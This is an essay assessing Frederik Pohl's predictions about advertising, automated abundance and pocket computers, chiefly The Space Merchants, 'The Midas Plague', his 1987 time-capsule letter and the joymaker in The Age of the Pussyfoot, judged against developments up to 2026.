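# Frederik Pohl's track record as a forecaster of computing and automation

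## Who Pohl was and how his predictions can be judged

Frederik Pohl (1919–2013) was an American science fiction writer and editor. His stories describe pocket computer terminals, programs that conduct psychotherapy, human minds copied into machines, and factories that make more goods than people can use. He had little formal training in these subjects. He left Brooklyn Tech, a New York high school, without graduating, according to Locus' obituary *Frederik Pohl (1919-2013)*. In the 1930s he helped found the Futurians, a group of New York fans whose members included Isaac Asimov and Pohl's later co-author Cyril Kornbluth. The Futurians thought science fiction could serve as social criticism, and MIT's profile *Frederik Pohl* (1997) credits them with a turn from heroic inventors towards ordinary people living in future societies. The heroes of Pohl's 1950s fiction were often executives and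 advertising men who worried about their bills.

Pohl worked as an advertising copywriter after the Second World War. He was also a literary agent, and from late 1961 to mid-1969 he edited the magazines *Galaxy* and *If*, where his job included reading other writers' ideas about the future. He wrote well over 200 stories besides his novels, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Pohl, Frederik*. He took part in the World Future Society, whose members looked for ways to forecast events. From 2009 until his death he kept a blog about his life, science and politics, according to Fancyclopedia's *The Way the Future Blogs*.

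### What Pohl thought prediction was worth

Pohl explained his view of prediction at length in a filmed lecture, *The Ideas in Science Fiction*, for a series that the novelist James Gunn made at the University of Kansas. The library record for the University of Kansas video (1973) gives the copyright year, but the talk may be up to three years older. Gunn began filming in the autumn of 1969, according to Chris McKitterick, a later director of Gunn's science fiction centre, and a companion film, Asimov, Ellison and colleagues' *New directions in science fiction* (1970), carries copyright dates from 1970 to 1973. In the lecture, Pohl spoke of "the permissive '70s" and mentioned a Heinlein novel that came out in 1970. But he also said that about a fifth of the time between the writing of *The Space Merchants* (around 1950) and its setting (around 2000) had passed, which must be a slip because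 it would put the lecture in 1960.

Pohl began with the usual boast that science fiction had described space travel, television, radar and atomic bombs before they existed. He agreed that it had, but declined to take credit for it. "Even a broken clock is right twice a day," he said, and writers had invented so many tens of thousands of machines that it would be remarkable if none had come true.

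Pohl also doubted that an accurate prediction would be worth having. He reasoned that people want to know the future so that they can change it to their advantage, but a future they can change cannot be predicted with certainty. The only useful predictions are therefore incomplete ones, which leave room to act, or unreliable ones, which some action can prove wrong. His example was a fortune-teller who sees in the tea leaves that a truck will kill her customer outside the shop. If the death is certain, hearing about it does not help the customer. If it is only a danger, he can wait for the truck to pass, and the prediction turns out wrong because he used it.

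This argument is sound as far as it goes, but it excuses less than it seems to. A flood forecast can be exactly right about the river and still be useful, because people can choose how to respond. Many predictions about machines are similar. Readers of *Galaxy* could not stop computers from shrinking, so it is fair to count such predictions as right or wrong. The argument matters much more for warnings, because a warning comes out false if people heed it, and a simple tally would count that success as an error.

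Pohl called much serious science fiction "cautionary rather than predictive". He said that Orwell and Huxley took a few trends of their own time to an absurd extreme to show the harm in them. David H. Keller had done the same with motoring in "The Revolt of the Pedestrians", where people have driven for so long that their legs have withered to stumps. Pohl compared such stories to a dentist's warning that a patient will lose a tooth if it isn't filled, except that the stories leave the "if" unstated. He also judged *The Space Merchants*, which he wrote with Kornbluth, as a cautionary story, and found that its central warning had not come true but some of its background details had.

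Pohl wavered on whether warnings work. In "The Politics of Prophecy", a 1993 essay that Wagar summarises in *Governing the Future*, he credited Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* with helping to check the spread of Stalinism, and novels such as Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* with helping to prevent nuclear war. He was more careful in *The Study of Science Fiction* (1997), where he wrote that Shute's novel "may have played a part" and left it to others to argue that Orwell's book had helped to avert a real worldwide tyranny. Late in life he told his biographer Michael R. Page that science fiction gives useful warnings "which no one pays any attention to", a remark quoted in University of Illinois Press' *Five quotes from Frederik Pohl*. It is hard to see what evidence could settle the matter, because no warning can fail if it counts as accurate when the danger arrives and as effective when it does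 not.

Pohl said in the lecture that science fiction offers "a sort of a mail order catalog of possible alternate futures" rather than predictions. Readers can draw up a shopping list from it and then try to bring about the futures they like. He acknowledged that each writer makes hundreds of statements about the future, most of which contradict one another. If any one of Heinlein's four most recent major novels came true, he said, the other three could not.

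Think tanks such as the RAND Corporation were compiling catalogues of their own, but Pohl thought novelists had an advantage over them. He imagined a RAND analyst and a science fiction writer at the Sermon on the Mount, each trying to predict what might come of Christ's teaching. The analyst, with luck, would foresee St Peter's basilica, the massacre of Christians in the arena and perhaps the Crusades. Only the writer would foresee the Spanish Inquisition, or Thursday-night bingo at the local church. Pohl called these the "second- and third-order derivatives" of a trend, meaning the effects of its effects. The example is very funny, but it is weak evidence for the novelist's advantage because Pohl already knew what had happened.

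He kept to this position for the rest of his life. In *The Study of Science Fiction* he wrote that the early futurologists had devised many formal methods but rarely got an accurate forecast from any of them. One was Delphi, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds and sees the group's answers in between; he was still discussing it in an interview with the podcaster Stephen Euin Cobb (2010). Pohl did not blame the methods. He cited Dennis Gabor, whom he called the leading futurologist, for the view that people cannot predict the future, only invent it. Futurologists had therefore turned to what they called normative forecasting, in which they listed possible events, rated how desirable each was, and looked for present decisions that would make the good ones more likely.

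In late 2008 Pohl told Vice that if he had ever predicted anything, "it's been an accident", and that none of the World Future Society's ideas for forecasting had succeeded. He gave the example of the Moon landing, which happened in 1969 because John Kennedy decided on it. That example favours his side, because one president's decision is hard to foresee. But many engineers in competing firms made computers smaller, and a forecaster could follow that trend without knowing what any one of them would decide.

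### The automobile and the traffic jam

The best-known remark on prediction attributed to Pohl is that a good story should foresee "not the automobile but the traffic jam". It is unclear where he said it, or whether he did. Goodreads' *Frederik Pohl Quotes*, a page the site does not verify, gives the sentence without a work or date, and no dated source has turned up.

Other writers published the idea early. Garson O'Toole (2025), in *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution*, quotes a 1953 essay in which Asimov said that predicting an automobile in 1880 was easy but predicting "a traffic problem" was very hard. According to a forum post, *Asimov on science fiction*, Asimov returned to the idea in 1965 with an imaginary 1880 story called "Crunch!", whose hero spends his day looking for somewhere to park. In "Pandora's Box", which appeared in a 1966 collection,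 Heinlein wrote that many people had foreseen the success of the horseless carriage, but he knew of no writer who had foreseen its effect on the courting and mating habits of Americans. By 1972 the editor Gardner Dozois had added the drive-in cinema as a middle step. He said that most science fiction could predict the car and some could predict the drive-in, but stories that could predict what the drive-in did to teenage sexual behaviour were "vanishingly rare".

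Asimov, Heinlein and Dozois all said that people seldom predict the consequences of an invention. The version credited to Pohl makes doing so the standard for a good story. The attribution is plausible because the line is close in spirit to the bingo joke. The standard is also demanding for Pohl himself, because a writer who describes a pocket computer but not its consequences has done only the easier part.

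### Counting the misses

In the lecture Pohl said that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever compiled a "batting average" for science fiction, the baseball figure that divides hits by attempts. He could not say whether the record was good or bad. According to his later account, the Hudson Institute, another think tank, once had a researcher tabulate the predictions in A. E. van Vogt's works, though tabulating predictions does not by itself show how many came true.

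Three of Pohl's contemporaries have had their predictions scored. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) reported on a study of Asimov, Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke that he had asked the firm Arb Research to do. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored the hundreds of predictions it found. Asimov was right about half the time. Clarke was right about as often, though his correct predictions were less impressive, and Heinlein was right closer to 35 percent of the time. Arb also graded the difficulty of predictions on a five-point scale, from what was already generally known to what no existing trend suggested. Difficulty matters because some of Heinlein's correct predictions were about as easy as predicting that there would be no time travel.

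Karnofsky judged the overall record "fine" but conceded that he had no clear benchmark for saying so. The programmer Dan Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists as his sample and reached the opposite conclusion. A forum summary, *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, describes the record as quite bad.

Arb left out fiction, which is most of what Pohl wrote. A story contains many statements about the future that the writer never asserted. Jonny Spicer describes a similar limit in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, for which he had language models repeat part of Arb's work on a newspaper article by Asimov. In a typical run, the software found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same score. But the predictions were fairly explicit, and Spicer did not know whether the method would work on texts that only imply them.

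Without a full count, people remember the hits. SF Encyclopedia's *Prediction* estimates that for every correct prediction in the genre, a dozen were wrong or were right only if one stretches the facts, as when admirers of 1930s death rays point to the laser. The critic Gary Westfahl (2009) sees nothing in the writing of science fiction that would give an author foresight, but a prolific author can still get some predictions right by luck. As an invented example, suppose a writer with no foresight publishes 200 stories with two checkable inventions in each, and each invention has a 2 percent chance of turning up in reality anyway. He can expect 400 × 0.02 = 8 hits. If the outcomes are independent, his chance of scoring none is 0.98 to the power of 400, or about 1 in 3,200.

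Those eight would seem prophetic to anyone who had not read the other 392. If readers accept looser resemblances, so that the chance of a match rises to 4 percent, the expected number doubles to 16 even though the writer's foresight is no better. Another writer who made only 20 predictions of the same difficulty and got eight right would have a hit rate of 40 percent and a far better claim to foresight. A writer can also improve his chances of being right about something by writing contradictory stories, such as one about a crowded future and another about an empty one.

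### Three kinds of statement

Judging Pohl's record fairly requires separating his plain forecasts from his satirical warnings and story devices. In a plain forecast, he said in his own voice that something would happen, with or without a date, and he was right or wrong. His satirical warnings are stories that exaggerate a trend of their day to show its danger, without claiming that the exaggerated version will arrive. A reasonable test for these is whether he chose a trend that mattered and whether it kept growing. Story devices are inventions that the plot needs, such as the joymaker, the portable computer terminal in his novel *The Age of the Pussyfoot*. Pohl deserves only modest credit if a device later resembles a real product, and more if he worked out how people would use it and what would follow.

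The distinctions are not always clear. A letter he wrote in 1987 for a time capsule reads as a plain forecast, but in 2012 he admitted that he had been hedging his bets, according to Gizmodo's *RIP Sci-Fi Author Frederik Pohl*.

The device, its social effect and its timing also need separate scores, because a writer can get any one of them right and the others wrong. Timing is the easiest to fudge, because a forecast with no date can't be proved wrong, however long it goes unfulfilled. Misses should count wherever they occur, including in passages that people cite for a correct prediction.

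*Gladiator-at-Law* (1955), another novel with Kornbluth, has a passage of this sort, which MIT's profile quotes as a caution against treating science fiction writers as prophets. A television producer plans a gladiatorial show by watching a computer simulate it in miniature, with tiny figures of light for the fighters. The profile counts the simulation as a correct prediction, since producers did come to plan costly productions on computers. The novel is clearly wrong about the punch cards that an assistant uses to feed the design into the machine. The social effect is the most interesting part and the hardest to judge. The producer has heard the wounded cry out in the real arena, but he thinks of the fighters only as the little figures on his table. Judging whether simulation has that effect on its users would take evidence about their behaviour, beyond the fact that the technology arrived.

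## Advertising, automated plenty and compulsory consumption: from 1952 to the present

Pohl's first big subject as a satirist was advertising, a business he had worked in as a copywriter. *Galaxy* serialised "Gravy Planet", his novel with Kornbluth, in the summer of 1952, and Ballantine published it as *The Space Merchants* the next year. According to *Consumerism Run Amok* (2022), a column on the novel, he had taken the copywriting job partly to research the book.

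The narrator, Mitch Courtenay, is a star copywriter at Fowler Schocken, one of the agencies that in effect govern a crowded and polluted Earth. He is assigned to sell one-way trips to Venus, where almost nobody could survive. Gizmodo's *The best science fiction novel about Madison Ave you’ll ever read* describes the President as a harried little man who begs business leaders for a few minutes of their time. Firms can legally make war on one another, and critics of advertising undergo a "brain burn". Ordinary consumers are lucky to rent a stair to sleep on in a Manhattan office tower.

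Advertisers in the novel keep their customers with drugs as well as slogans. Courtenay experiences this when kidnappers take away his identity and he has to work for Chlorella, a synthetic food company. In a passage that the blog The Sinister Science quotes, he lights a Starr cigarette, which makes him think of Popsie, a soft drink. Popsie makes him think of Crunchies, a snack, and Crunchies make him think of Starrs.

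These cravings help keep him in debt. Ryder (2022), in *Lessons from science fiction*, quotes the sums. Courtenay comes off shift dehydrated, as the company intends, and buys a squirt of Popsie for 25 cents, which comes out of his pay. One squirt isn't enough, so he buys another. He also pays interest on what he borrows, and after one payday his debt has grown by eight dollars. Horton (2024), in *The Space Merchants, by Frederik Pohl*, explains that contracts at Chlorella expire in theory, but that the company can extend them for workers in debt. The company can therefore keep a worker indefinitely if he always spends slightly more than he earns.

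The opposition in *The Space Merchants* is an underground movement of Conservationists, or "Consies". In closing chapters printed only in the magazine, Courtenay goes to a Conservationist colony on Venus, where people return used metals to the soil or collect and rework them. Booker Horror's *Frederik Pohl and C. M. Kornbluth* considers this environmentalism, ten years before Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, probably the most forward-looking part of the book.

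### Pohl's verdict on the novel

Both Booker Horror and SF Encyclopedia call *The Space Merchants* "remarkably prescient", but Pohl was more critical. In his University of Kansas lecture, he said its thesis was that by about the end of the century advertising would determine essentially everything people did, instead of, he joked, "the 90% or so that's true today". He could not say that the industry had moved much in that direction.

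Pohl was surprised, though, by how much of the background had come true. People in the novel wear filters against the polluted air, and he had recently seen such filters in Tokyo and London and could see them any day in Los Angeles or New York. Overpopulation had become an urgent danger. The novel also describes the destruction of fresh water, which he thought had happened to Lake Erie and most of the rivers of the eastern United States.

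Pohl was right about these details, but they were not hard to predict. Los Angeles already had notorious smog in the 1940s, and London's deadliest smog came in December 1952, a few months after the serial ended. He and Kornbluth deserve more credit for making conservation the main political conflict of their imagined future when it was still a minor issue.

The date by which the central claim should come true is uncertain. In his lecture, Pohl set the story around 2000. Horton placed it in 2039 in an essay for a fanzine issue on work, edited by Rokne, Wakaruk and colleagues (2024), but a few decades after 2039 in his review. Pohl removed the year for a revised edition in 2011, so that version gives no date against which to check the claim.

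Pohl said in the lecture that advertising remained a danger to guard against, and there is no sign that he ever changed his mind. He returned to the subject in a sequel, *The Merchants' War* (1984), whose copywriter hero becomes addicted to a soft drink. In 2011 he revised *The Space Merchants*, correcting some scientific and logical errors, changing company names and adding a preface about the book's origins and his work with Kornbluth. The reviewer in Publishers Weekly's *The Space Merchants* (2011) thought the new references, which included Wal-Mart and Enron, only made the novel's 1950s attitudes and gender stereotypes more obvious. Courtenay's wife is a surgeon, for instance, but he expects her to cook and clean.

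The new names can also mislead anyone counting predictions, so a fair count has to use the 1953 text. When Horton read the revised text, he briefly thought that Pohl and Kornbluth had foreseen FedEx.

### The economy of "The Midas Plague"

In Pohl's "The Midas Plague" (*Galaxy*, April 1954), energy is cheap and robots run factories that turn out far more than anybody wants. The government responds by issuing ration stamps rather than slowing production. EBSCO explains that these stamps oblige people to use goods up rather than permitting them to buy goods, as ordinary ration stamps do.

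Each person's consumption quota falls as his status rises. Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, April 1954* describes people at the bottom struggling to consume mansions, luxury cars and enormous meals, while those at the top enjoy one-room houses and may not need to own a car. Work is also a privilege, and richer people are allowed more of it. The hero, Morey Fry, works one day a week because consuming takes up the rest of his time. His wife comes from a well-off family that had to consume very little, and she finds his way of life hard to bear.

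Morey eventually sets his household robots to use up the goods for him. He comes home to find the butler in his golf shoes, hitting balls against a wall and replacing each one when it is ragged. Morey adds "satisfaction circuits", which make the robots enjoy wearing things out. The robots now have a reason to work, because the more they make, the more they can enjoy. The authorities, who had feared waste, hail him as a genius.

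Pohl got the premise from H. L. Gold, then the editor of *Galaxy*. *The Sinister Science* quotes an introduction by the writer Barry Malzberg, who says Gold had offered it to almost all his regular contributors, including Pohl, and they all told him nobody would believe it. Pohl gave in only because Gold kept pressing him. In his memoir, *The Way the Future Was*, Pohl wrote that this was one of only two stories that other people had suggested to him, and that he was chagrined to like them better than most of his own. It would be odd to treat the story as a forecast when Pohl himself had said nobody would believe the idea.

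Critics have mostly attacked the solution. In 1957 Damon Knight asked why Morey didn't simply flush the surplus down the drain, and complained that everyone in the story hails the robot scheme as revolutionary when readers would have thought of it thirty pages earlier. David Langford, in Ansible's *Midas World*, also objected to the ending, asking, "Why now and not before?" The story has no good answer, since the robots were there all along.

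A more basic economic objection is that firms have no reason to make goods people don't want. Suppose robots can make 100 shirts a week and people want 30. A firm that pays for cloth and energy will make about 30, or cut its price and sell a few more, and leave the remaining machines idle. In Pohl's society it makes all 100, and the law requires people to wear out the 70 they don't want. Interweave Consulting's *Rent Seeking in SF* (2025) suggests that producers must have gained control of the government. Economists call this rent seeking, which means using political influence to secure income without creating anything of value. The blog compares the consumption quotas with payments to American farmers for destroying crops.

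That makes the premise less silly, though it reads a good deal into the original story. Pohl supplied such a motive only later, in *Midas World* (1983), which combines "The Midas Plague" with other stories. In its opening chapter, an inventor perfects fusion power, hoping to end scarcity, but corporations seize it and encourage wasteful consumption.

The other 1980s additions are about the robots. One robot runs for Congress against a human champion of robot rights, and a farm robot loses its job and is retrained as a mugger. In the last story, the robots in an apartment block worry that humans moving in will make it less respectable.

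Ryder connects "The Midas Plague" to the present through the "prosumer", a term the futurist Alvin Toffler introduced in 1980 for someone who both produces and consumes. Pohl's robots literally do both, since they want the goods they make. *Lessons from science fiction* finds the same loop of production and consumption in social media, where users produce the posts that other users consume, companies sell advertising around them, and people gain status by displaying what they have bought. Another example is Uber, whose drivers and passengers rate each other, so the customer's behaviour becomes part of the service.

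Ryder concedes that Pohl did not predict social media specifically. The loop is fairly similar, but Morey consumes because the law requires it and is delighted to stop, whereas nobody is required to use Instagram. *The Space Merchants*, in which people crave what is bad for them, is a much closer comparison.

### The letter to 2012

Pohl's clearest forecast about work and wealth is his 1987 time-capsule letter, which the capsule's organisers opened in 2012. He predicted that its readers would live in a peaceful world with hardly any weapons. Machines would do the most unpleasant jobs, in heavy industry, mining and large-scale farming, and most of the work left to humans would be "in some sense creative". The average person would live about as well as a millionaire of 1987.

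Gizmodo, which published the letter after his death, also printed his reasons. He called these "low-probability predictions" because the trends he could see pointed to all-out nuclear war. He made them anyway because the letter would be right if the world became a utopia, and if the world destroyed itself, there would probably be nobody left to say he was wrong.

The joke assumes that the future can only be utopia or ruin, so that anyone able to read the letter would find it correct. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 1987 utopia had a 5 percent chance, nuclear war 15 percent and something in between 80 percent. Nuclear war would leave nobody to read the letter. Utopia makes up only 5 of the remaining 85 percentage points, so the letter would have about a 6 percent chance of being right when somebody opened it.

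When Gizmodo's writer contacted him in 2012, Pohl had forgotten the letter and said he had not taken it very seriously. He had wanted to hedge his bets and to teach the other participants a moral lesson. But he said he really had expected either "a planet of peace and reason" or a post-nuclear wreck. The outcome was somewhere in between. He blamed the Supreme Court's decision on the 2000 presidential election, which in his view led to a couple of smaller wars instead of peace or one big war. By 2012 the environment worried him most.

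His reason for expecting wealth was also weak. In the letter, he attributes the millionaire's standard of living to the end of military spending, not to automation. In 1987 the United States spent about 6 percent of its national output on its military, so saving all of that could not have made the average household rich.

### How the claims look in 2026

Advertising has become more powerful since Pohl's lecture. It pays for search engines and social networks that billions of people use, and the companies that run them use records of each person's behaviour to choose which advertisements to show. Ryder compares Facebook to Fowler Schocken because it operates across borders and is very hard for any government to regulate. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for some American users, and promised to label them and keep them from influencing the answers.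 People go to an assistant for advice, so if a company broke such a promise, a paid recommendation would be harder to spot than a commercial.

Advertising was therefore a better target than Pohl thought around 1970, although it still does not determine nearly everything people do. He and Kornbluth did not foresee personally targeted advertising, since the slogans in Courtenay's head are the ones everybody hears. They were more accurate about addictive products. In 2006 a US federal court found that the major cigarette makers had manipulated nicotine to create and sustain addiction, though nobody has drugged the public's soft drinks to the extent the novel describes.

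Corporate rule remains an exaggeration. Technology companies have great influence in Washington, but less than Fowler Schocken has in the novel. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate dropped the ban after states complained, according to Graham (2026), in *Work in the Future*.

The background details that impressed Pohl have aged less well than the warning that disappointed him. London, Los Angeles and New York have much cleaner air than in 1970, largely because of laws against pollution. The world's population has more than doubled since then, but its growth has slowed sharply. The broader worry about using up the planet's resources was sound, and climate change has made it more serious, but the novel depicted pollution that people could block with nose filters.

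Automated plenty has arrived for some goods but not others. Factories have made clothes and electronics cheap, but housing is expensive in most large cities. Pohl imagined opposite futures for housing in two works published within two years of each other. The poor have far too much of it in "The Midas Plague", while tenants live on the stairs in *The Space Merchants*, which is closer to the truth.

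The one-day working week has not arrived either, and the five-day week is still standard in the United States, as it was in 1954. Graham notes that John Maynard Keynes expected in 1930 that machines would let people work less, and that Bill Gates said much the same of AI in 2025. Shorter hours depend on who receives the gains from automation, and workers' share of American national income has fallen since 2000, though economists disagree about how much of the fall is due to machines. The critic Gary Westfahl calls the assumption that everyone in the future will be well off the "fallacy of universal wealth". Pohl's 1987 letter is a clear case, while "The Midas Plague" makes the same assumption as a joke.

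The letter was partly right that machines would take over heavy labour, but this was an easy prediction because machines had already replaced most farm workers in rich countries. Pohl was wrong about which work would be left to people. Generative AI has moved quickly into writing, illustration, law and accounting, while humanoid robots still struggle with changing surroundings. The roboticist Ken Goldberg attributes the difference to training data. Developers could train chatbots on nearly the whole internet, but they have no comparable data on how to move and handle things. As a result, many office and creative workers now face more competition from AI than plumbers or cleaners do.

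*Midas World* says that everyone expected displaced workers to smash the robots, "But it didn't happen." It hasn't happened in factories so far. Some of the most visible protests against AI have come from writers, actors, animators and artists, who do the kind of work that Pohl expected machines to leave to people. Manual workers can also lose the creative part of a job. A worker at a South Korean restaurant where a machine now prepares the ramen said that it had reduced the workload, but that there was less pride in cooking the food.

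## The pocket computer of 1965 and the smartphone

Pohl's satires of the 1950s are full of robots, but the machine in his fiction that most resembles a modern product is the joymaker, a portable, voice-operated computer terminal in *The Age of the Pussyfoot*. *Galaxy* serialised the novel from October 1965 to February 1966, and it came out as a book in 1969.

The hero, Charles Forrester, dies in a fire, spends centuries in a freezer and wakes in 2527 with a quarter of a million dollars, which he takes for a fortune. The plot summary in Surf Wiki's *The Age of the Pussyfoot* dates the fire to 2027, but the list of characters on the same page gives 1969. A blogger found 1969 in both the magazine serial and a paperback, according to the review *The Age of the Pussyfoot, by Frederik Pohl* (2026). Forrester therefore knows only the telephones and computers of Pohl's own day, and somebody has to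 explain the joymaker to him.

The web page *Joymaker by Frederik Pohl from The Age of The Pussyfoot* reproduces part of Pohl's explanation of the joymaker, which combines "telephone, credit card, alarm clock, pocket bar, reference library, and full-time secretary". The device has little or no computing power of its own and relies on a radio link to the city's central computers, which its owner uses on what Pohl called a "shared-time, self-programming basis". Owners talk to their joymakers rather than type, and some joymakers look like small sceptres.

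### Time-sharing

Pohl got the idea from time-sharing, the 1960s method by which many users at separate terminals shared one large computer. Most computers then ran one job after another, and people handed in punched cards and came back later for the results. Letting one person use a computer interactively would have wasted most of its time. If a user takes 20 seconds to type each command and the computer takes a fifth of a second to carry it out, the computer is idle about 99 percent of the time. Time-sharing fills those gaps with other people's work, switching between users so fast that each seems to have the computer to himself.

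A Goodreads review quotes Pohl on Project MAC at MIT, the system behind the joymaker. It had two big IBM 7094s and about half a dozen "servant computers", and anyone with a remote console could use them. Thirty people could work on one large computer at once, according to the contents page of Scientific American's *Information* (1966). Robert Fano, one of the project's leaders, stressed in *Time-Sharing on Computers* that sharing a computer also let users communicate with each other. MIT programmers wrote an electronic mail command for their system in 1965.

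Pohl was therefore building on things that existed or that experts already expected. Computer scientists such as J. C. R. Licklider wanted people to be able to consult libraries of information from terminals. In April 1965, six months before the serial began, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote that integrated circuits would put computers, or at least terminals, in the home and make personal communications equipment portable. Pohl's contribution was to combine all this in one voice-operated device that almost everyone carries, and to build a society around it.

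### The joymaker's functions

The table compares the main uses of the joymaker, most of which Surf Wiki lists, with what people had in 2026.

| What the joymaker does | Closest equivalent in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stores spoken messages for its owner | Voicemail, voice notes and texts | Matched |
| Pays for purchases automatically | Phone wallets such as Apple Pay | Matched |
| Orders food, drink and other goods | Shopping and delivery apps | Matched |
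| Gives access to libraries from anywhere | The web and AI assistants | Matched |
| Works as a full-time secretary | AI assistants | Matched, but only recently |
| Locates other people | Location sharing | Matched |
| Carries announcements to a crowd | Emergency alerts and group calls | Partly matched |
| Teaches children, who have special models | School tablets and AI tutors | Partly matched |
| Lets a "reacter" earn money by trying products | Online product testing and paid rating of AI answers | Partly matched |
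| Monitors heartbeat and breathing, and sends help | Smartwatches | Matched |
| Dispenses drugs and drinks | Automated insulin pumps, for some people with diabetes | Mostly missed |

The pocket computer's secretarial function took the longest to become real. Apple added Siri to the iPhone in 2011, but for years voice assistants did little more than set alarms, look things up and carry out simple commands. Assistants built on large language models can draft letters, hold long conversations and complete tasks on websites, though they still make mistakes that a good secretary would not.

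Surf Wiki describes the medical functions as the only ones missing from modern devices. That is out of date for the sensors, since some smartwatches call the emergency services when the wearer falls hard and doesn't respond. It is still true of the dispenser, because although an insulin pump can adjust doses from a glucose sensor's readings, no phone dispenses stimulants or alcoholic drinks.

Pohl correctly predicted that pocket computers would share their owners' locations, but he was too optimistic about how much control owners would have. In the novel, owners decide who may see where they are. Phone users can make the same choice when sharing with friends, but many apps have also passed users' locations to data brokers, often without their knowledge.

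The strangest item in the table is the reacter, the job held by Adne Bensen, the woman Forrester becomes involved with. She tries new products and reports her reactions through her joymaker, and the central computer combines them with her psychological profile to estimate how well each product will sell. Her rating depends partly on how many potential customers she represents. Today companies can learn much of this by recording what millions of customers click on, without paying them. But AI developers do pay people for work like Adne's. Raters compare a model's answers, and the developer can use their choices to train a second model that predicts which answers other people will prefer.

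### Spending, exclusion and sabotage

Pohl also worked out some of what the joymaker would do to people, most clearly in its effect on Forrester's money. Payment is automatic, so Forrester doesn't notice what things cost, and the 20th-century foods he likes turn out to be luxuries. Another reviewer on Goodreads says his fortune amounts to a few weeks' spending money. He later loses everything he has left to fines after walking out of a job in the middle of a shift, against the joymaker's warnings.

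Experiments support the point about painless payment. Drazen Prelec and Duncan Simester reported in 2001 that business students bid about twice as much for basketball tickets when they expected to pay by credit card instead of cash. Later studies have generally found a smaller effect. Pohl was right about the direction of the effect at a time when few Americans had a general-purpose credit card.

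His account of exclusion is less accurate. People on the novel's Skid Row can't afford joymakers. They beg from rich visitors and eat in cash-only places with coin-operated joymakers at the tables. Phones became cheap enough that many poor people own one, often as their family's only computer. But about a quarter of the world's people were still offline in 2025, and those without a smartphone can have trouble paying for parking or using a bank. Pohl's Skid Row is also quite comfortable, unlike real ones.

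The novel's ending is about dependence on computers. An alien prisoner escapes, and most of humanity commits suicide to hide in the freezers from the expected invasion. A club of machine-haters then takes over the central computers with the aliens' help. Forrester can't call for help because the saboteurs have programmed every terminal against him. He walks up to an automated medic and cuts his own throat. The medic's original instructions to save lives override the saboteurs' changes, so it takes him to a medical facility, and he stops the revolution.

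Real networks have failed on a smaller scale, and often by accident. In July 2022 an error during an upgrade at Rogers, a Canadian telephone company, cut off more than 12 million customers. Debit payments failed across the country and some people could not reach emergency services. Pohl saw that putting telephone, payment and emergency services on one system would let them all fail together. But the system in the novel is easier to capture than the internet. The internet's ancestor, the Arpanet, had no single machine that all the others connected to, according to the Computer History Museum.

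### Where the computing happens

The joymaker's functions resemble a smartphone's much more than its internal design does. A joymaker that lost its radio link to the city's central computers would be nearly useless, but a phone without a signal can still take photographs, play films and run thousands of programs, because it has more computing power than the mainframes that inspired Pohl. This difference is easy to overlook because people tend to quote the list of functions. WhatCulture's *7 Science Fiction Predictions That Came True*, for example, quotes the sentence about the telephone and the credit card but leaves out the next one, about the central computers.

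Pohl had little excuse for missing this entirely. Moore, in the same article in which he predicted terminals, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year until at least 1975. But almost everyone who considered public access to computers in 1965 imagined shared ones, because a single IBM 7094 cost millions of dollars.

Pohl seems to have pictured computing as a service each city would provide, like water. Instead, Apple and Google control the software on nearly all smartphones, and private companies run most of the services people reach through them. He also gave little sense of how much ordinary people would make for strangers to read and watch. His characters' social life is based on constantly messaging each other, but they have nothing like YouTube or Wikipedia.

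AI assistants have brought computing partway back to Pohl's design. The largest language models need more memory and processing power than a phone has, so companies run them in data centres. Each user needs the servers for only a few seconds at a time, and the servers process many people's requests together to keep expensive chips busy. MIT shared computers in the 1960s for the same economic reason. Somebody who talks to an assistant through a phone uses the phone much as Forrester uses his joymaker.

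Calling this foresight would be generous. Pohl described the kind of computer he knew about. The industry then spent decades making desktop and pocket computers more powerful, before large AI models came to need more computing power than a phone has. Phones still do a lot of computing themselves, including running smaller AI models offline.

### "Perhaps not even five decades"

The joymaker is a story device, so its arrival by 2527 cannot usefully be scored as a forecast. But Pohl also wrote an author's note, which Author Wars' *Author's Note (The Age of the Pussyfoot)* dates to 1968, apologising for setting the book so far in the future. He did not really think it would take that long: "Not five centuries. Perhaps not even five decades."

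This is an explicit forecast, and it was very accurate about the joymaker. The five decades from 1968 ended in 2018. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, after 39 years and within Pohl's lifetime, and by 2018 about three-quarters of American adults had a smartphone.

Other writers did not commit themselves in this way. In Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's *The Mote in God's Eye* (1974), set about a thousand years from now, people carry pocket phones and pocket computers. Akin (2005), in *Pocketphone vs. Pocketcomp*, suggested that the two novelists had not realised how soon both devices would arrive, or that a single device would replace them. A novel's setting is weak evidence of what its writers expected, as Pohl's own note shows, but of the three, only Pohl put a better date in writing.

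The forecast looks worse if it covers the novel's whole world, as the natural reading suggests, because that world depends on reviving the dead as much as on the joymaker. Pohl had come across Robert Ettinger's proposal to freeze people until medicine could cure them. In January 1967, between the serial and the book, James Bedford became the first person frozen by supporters of the idea in the hope of revival. His body is still in storage, and nobody has revived a frozen human being. Pohl also hedged the forecast with "perhaps".

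### Whether anyone else saw it coming

In 2011 Pohl's publisher, Tor, ran a series of tributes to promote his novel *All the Lives He Led*, so praise was to be expected. In *What’s your Favorite Frederik Pohl novel*, Larry Niven and Neil Gaiman chose *The Age of the Pussyfoot*. Phyllis Eisenstein preferred *The Space Merchants* and mentioned *The Age of the Pussyfoot* only among several others that stood out in her memory. Niven praised Pohl for predicting many trends at once and compared the joymaker, which he misremembered as a "joystick", to the iPad. Gaiman wrote that he thought of it as phones turned into music players, secretaries, friends and credit cards, though Pohl's list of its functions includes nothing like a friend.

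The novelist David Brin went further and compared the joymaker to Jules Verne's submarine. He said the book was one of the only science fiction stories of the 1950s to 1970s in which nearly everybody owns and uses a computer, and to his knowledge "just about the only" one to foresee portable computerised assistants with all the functions of a modern phone.

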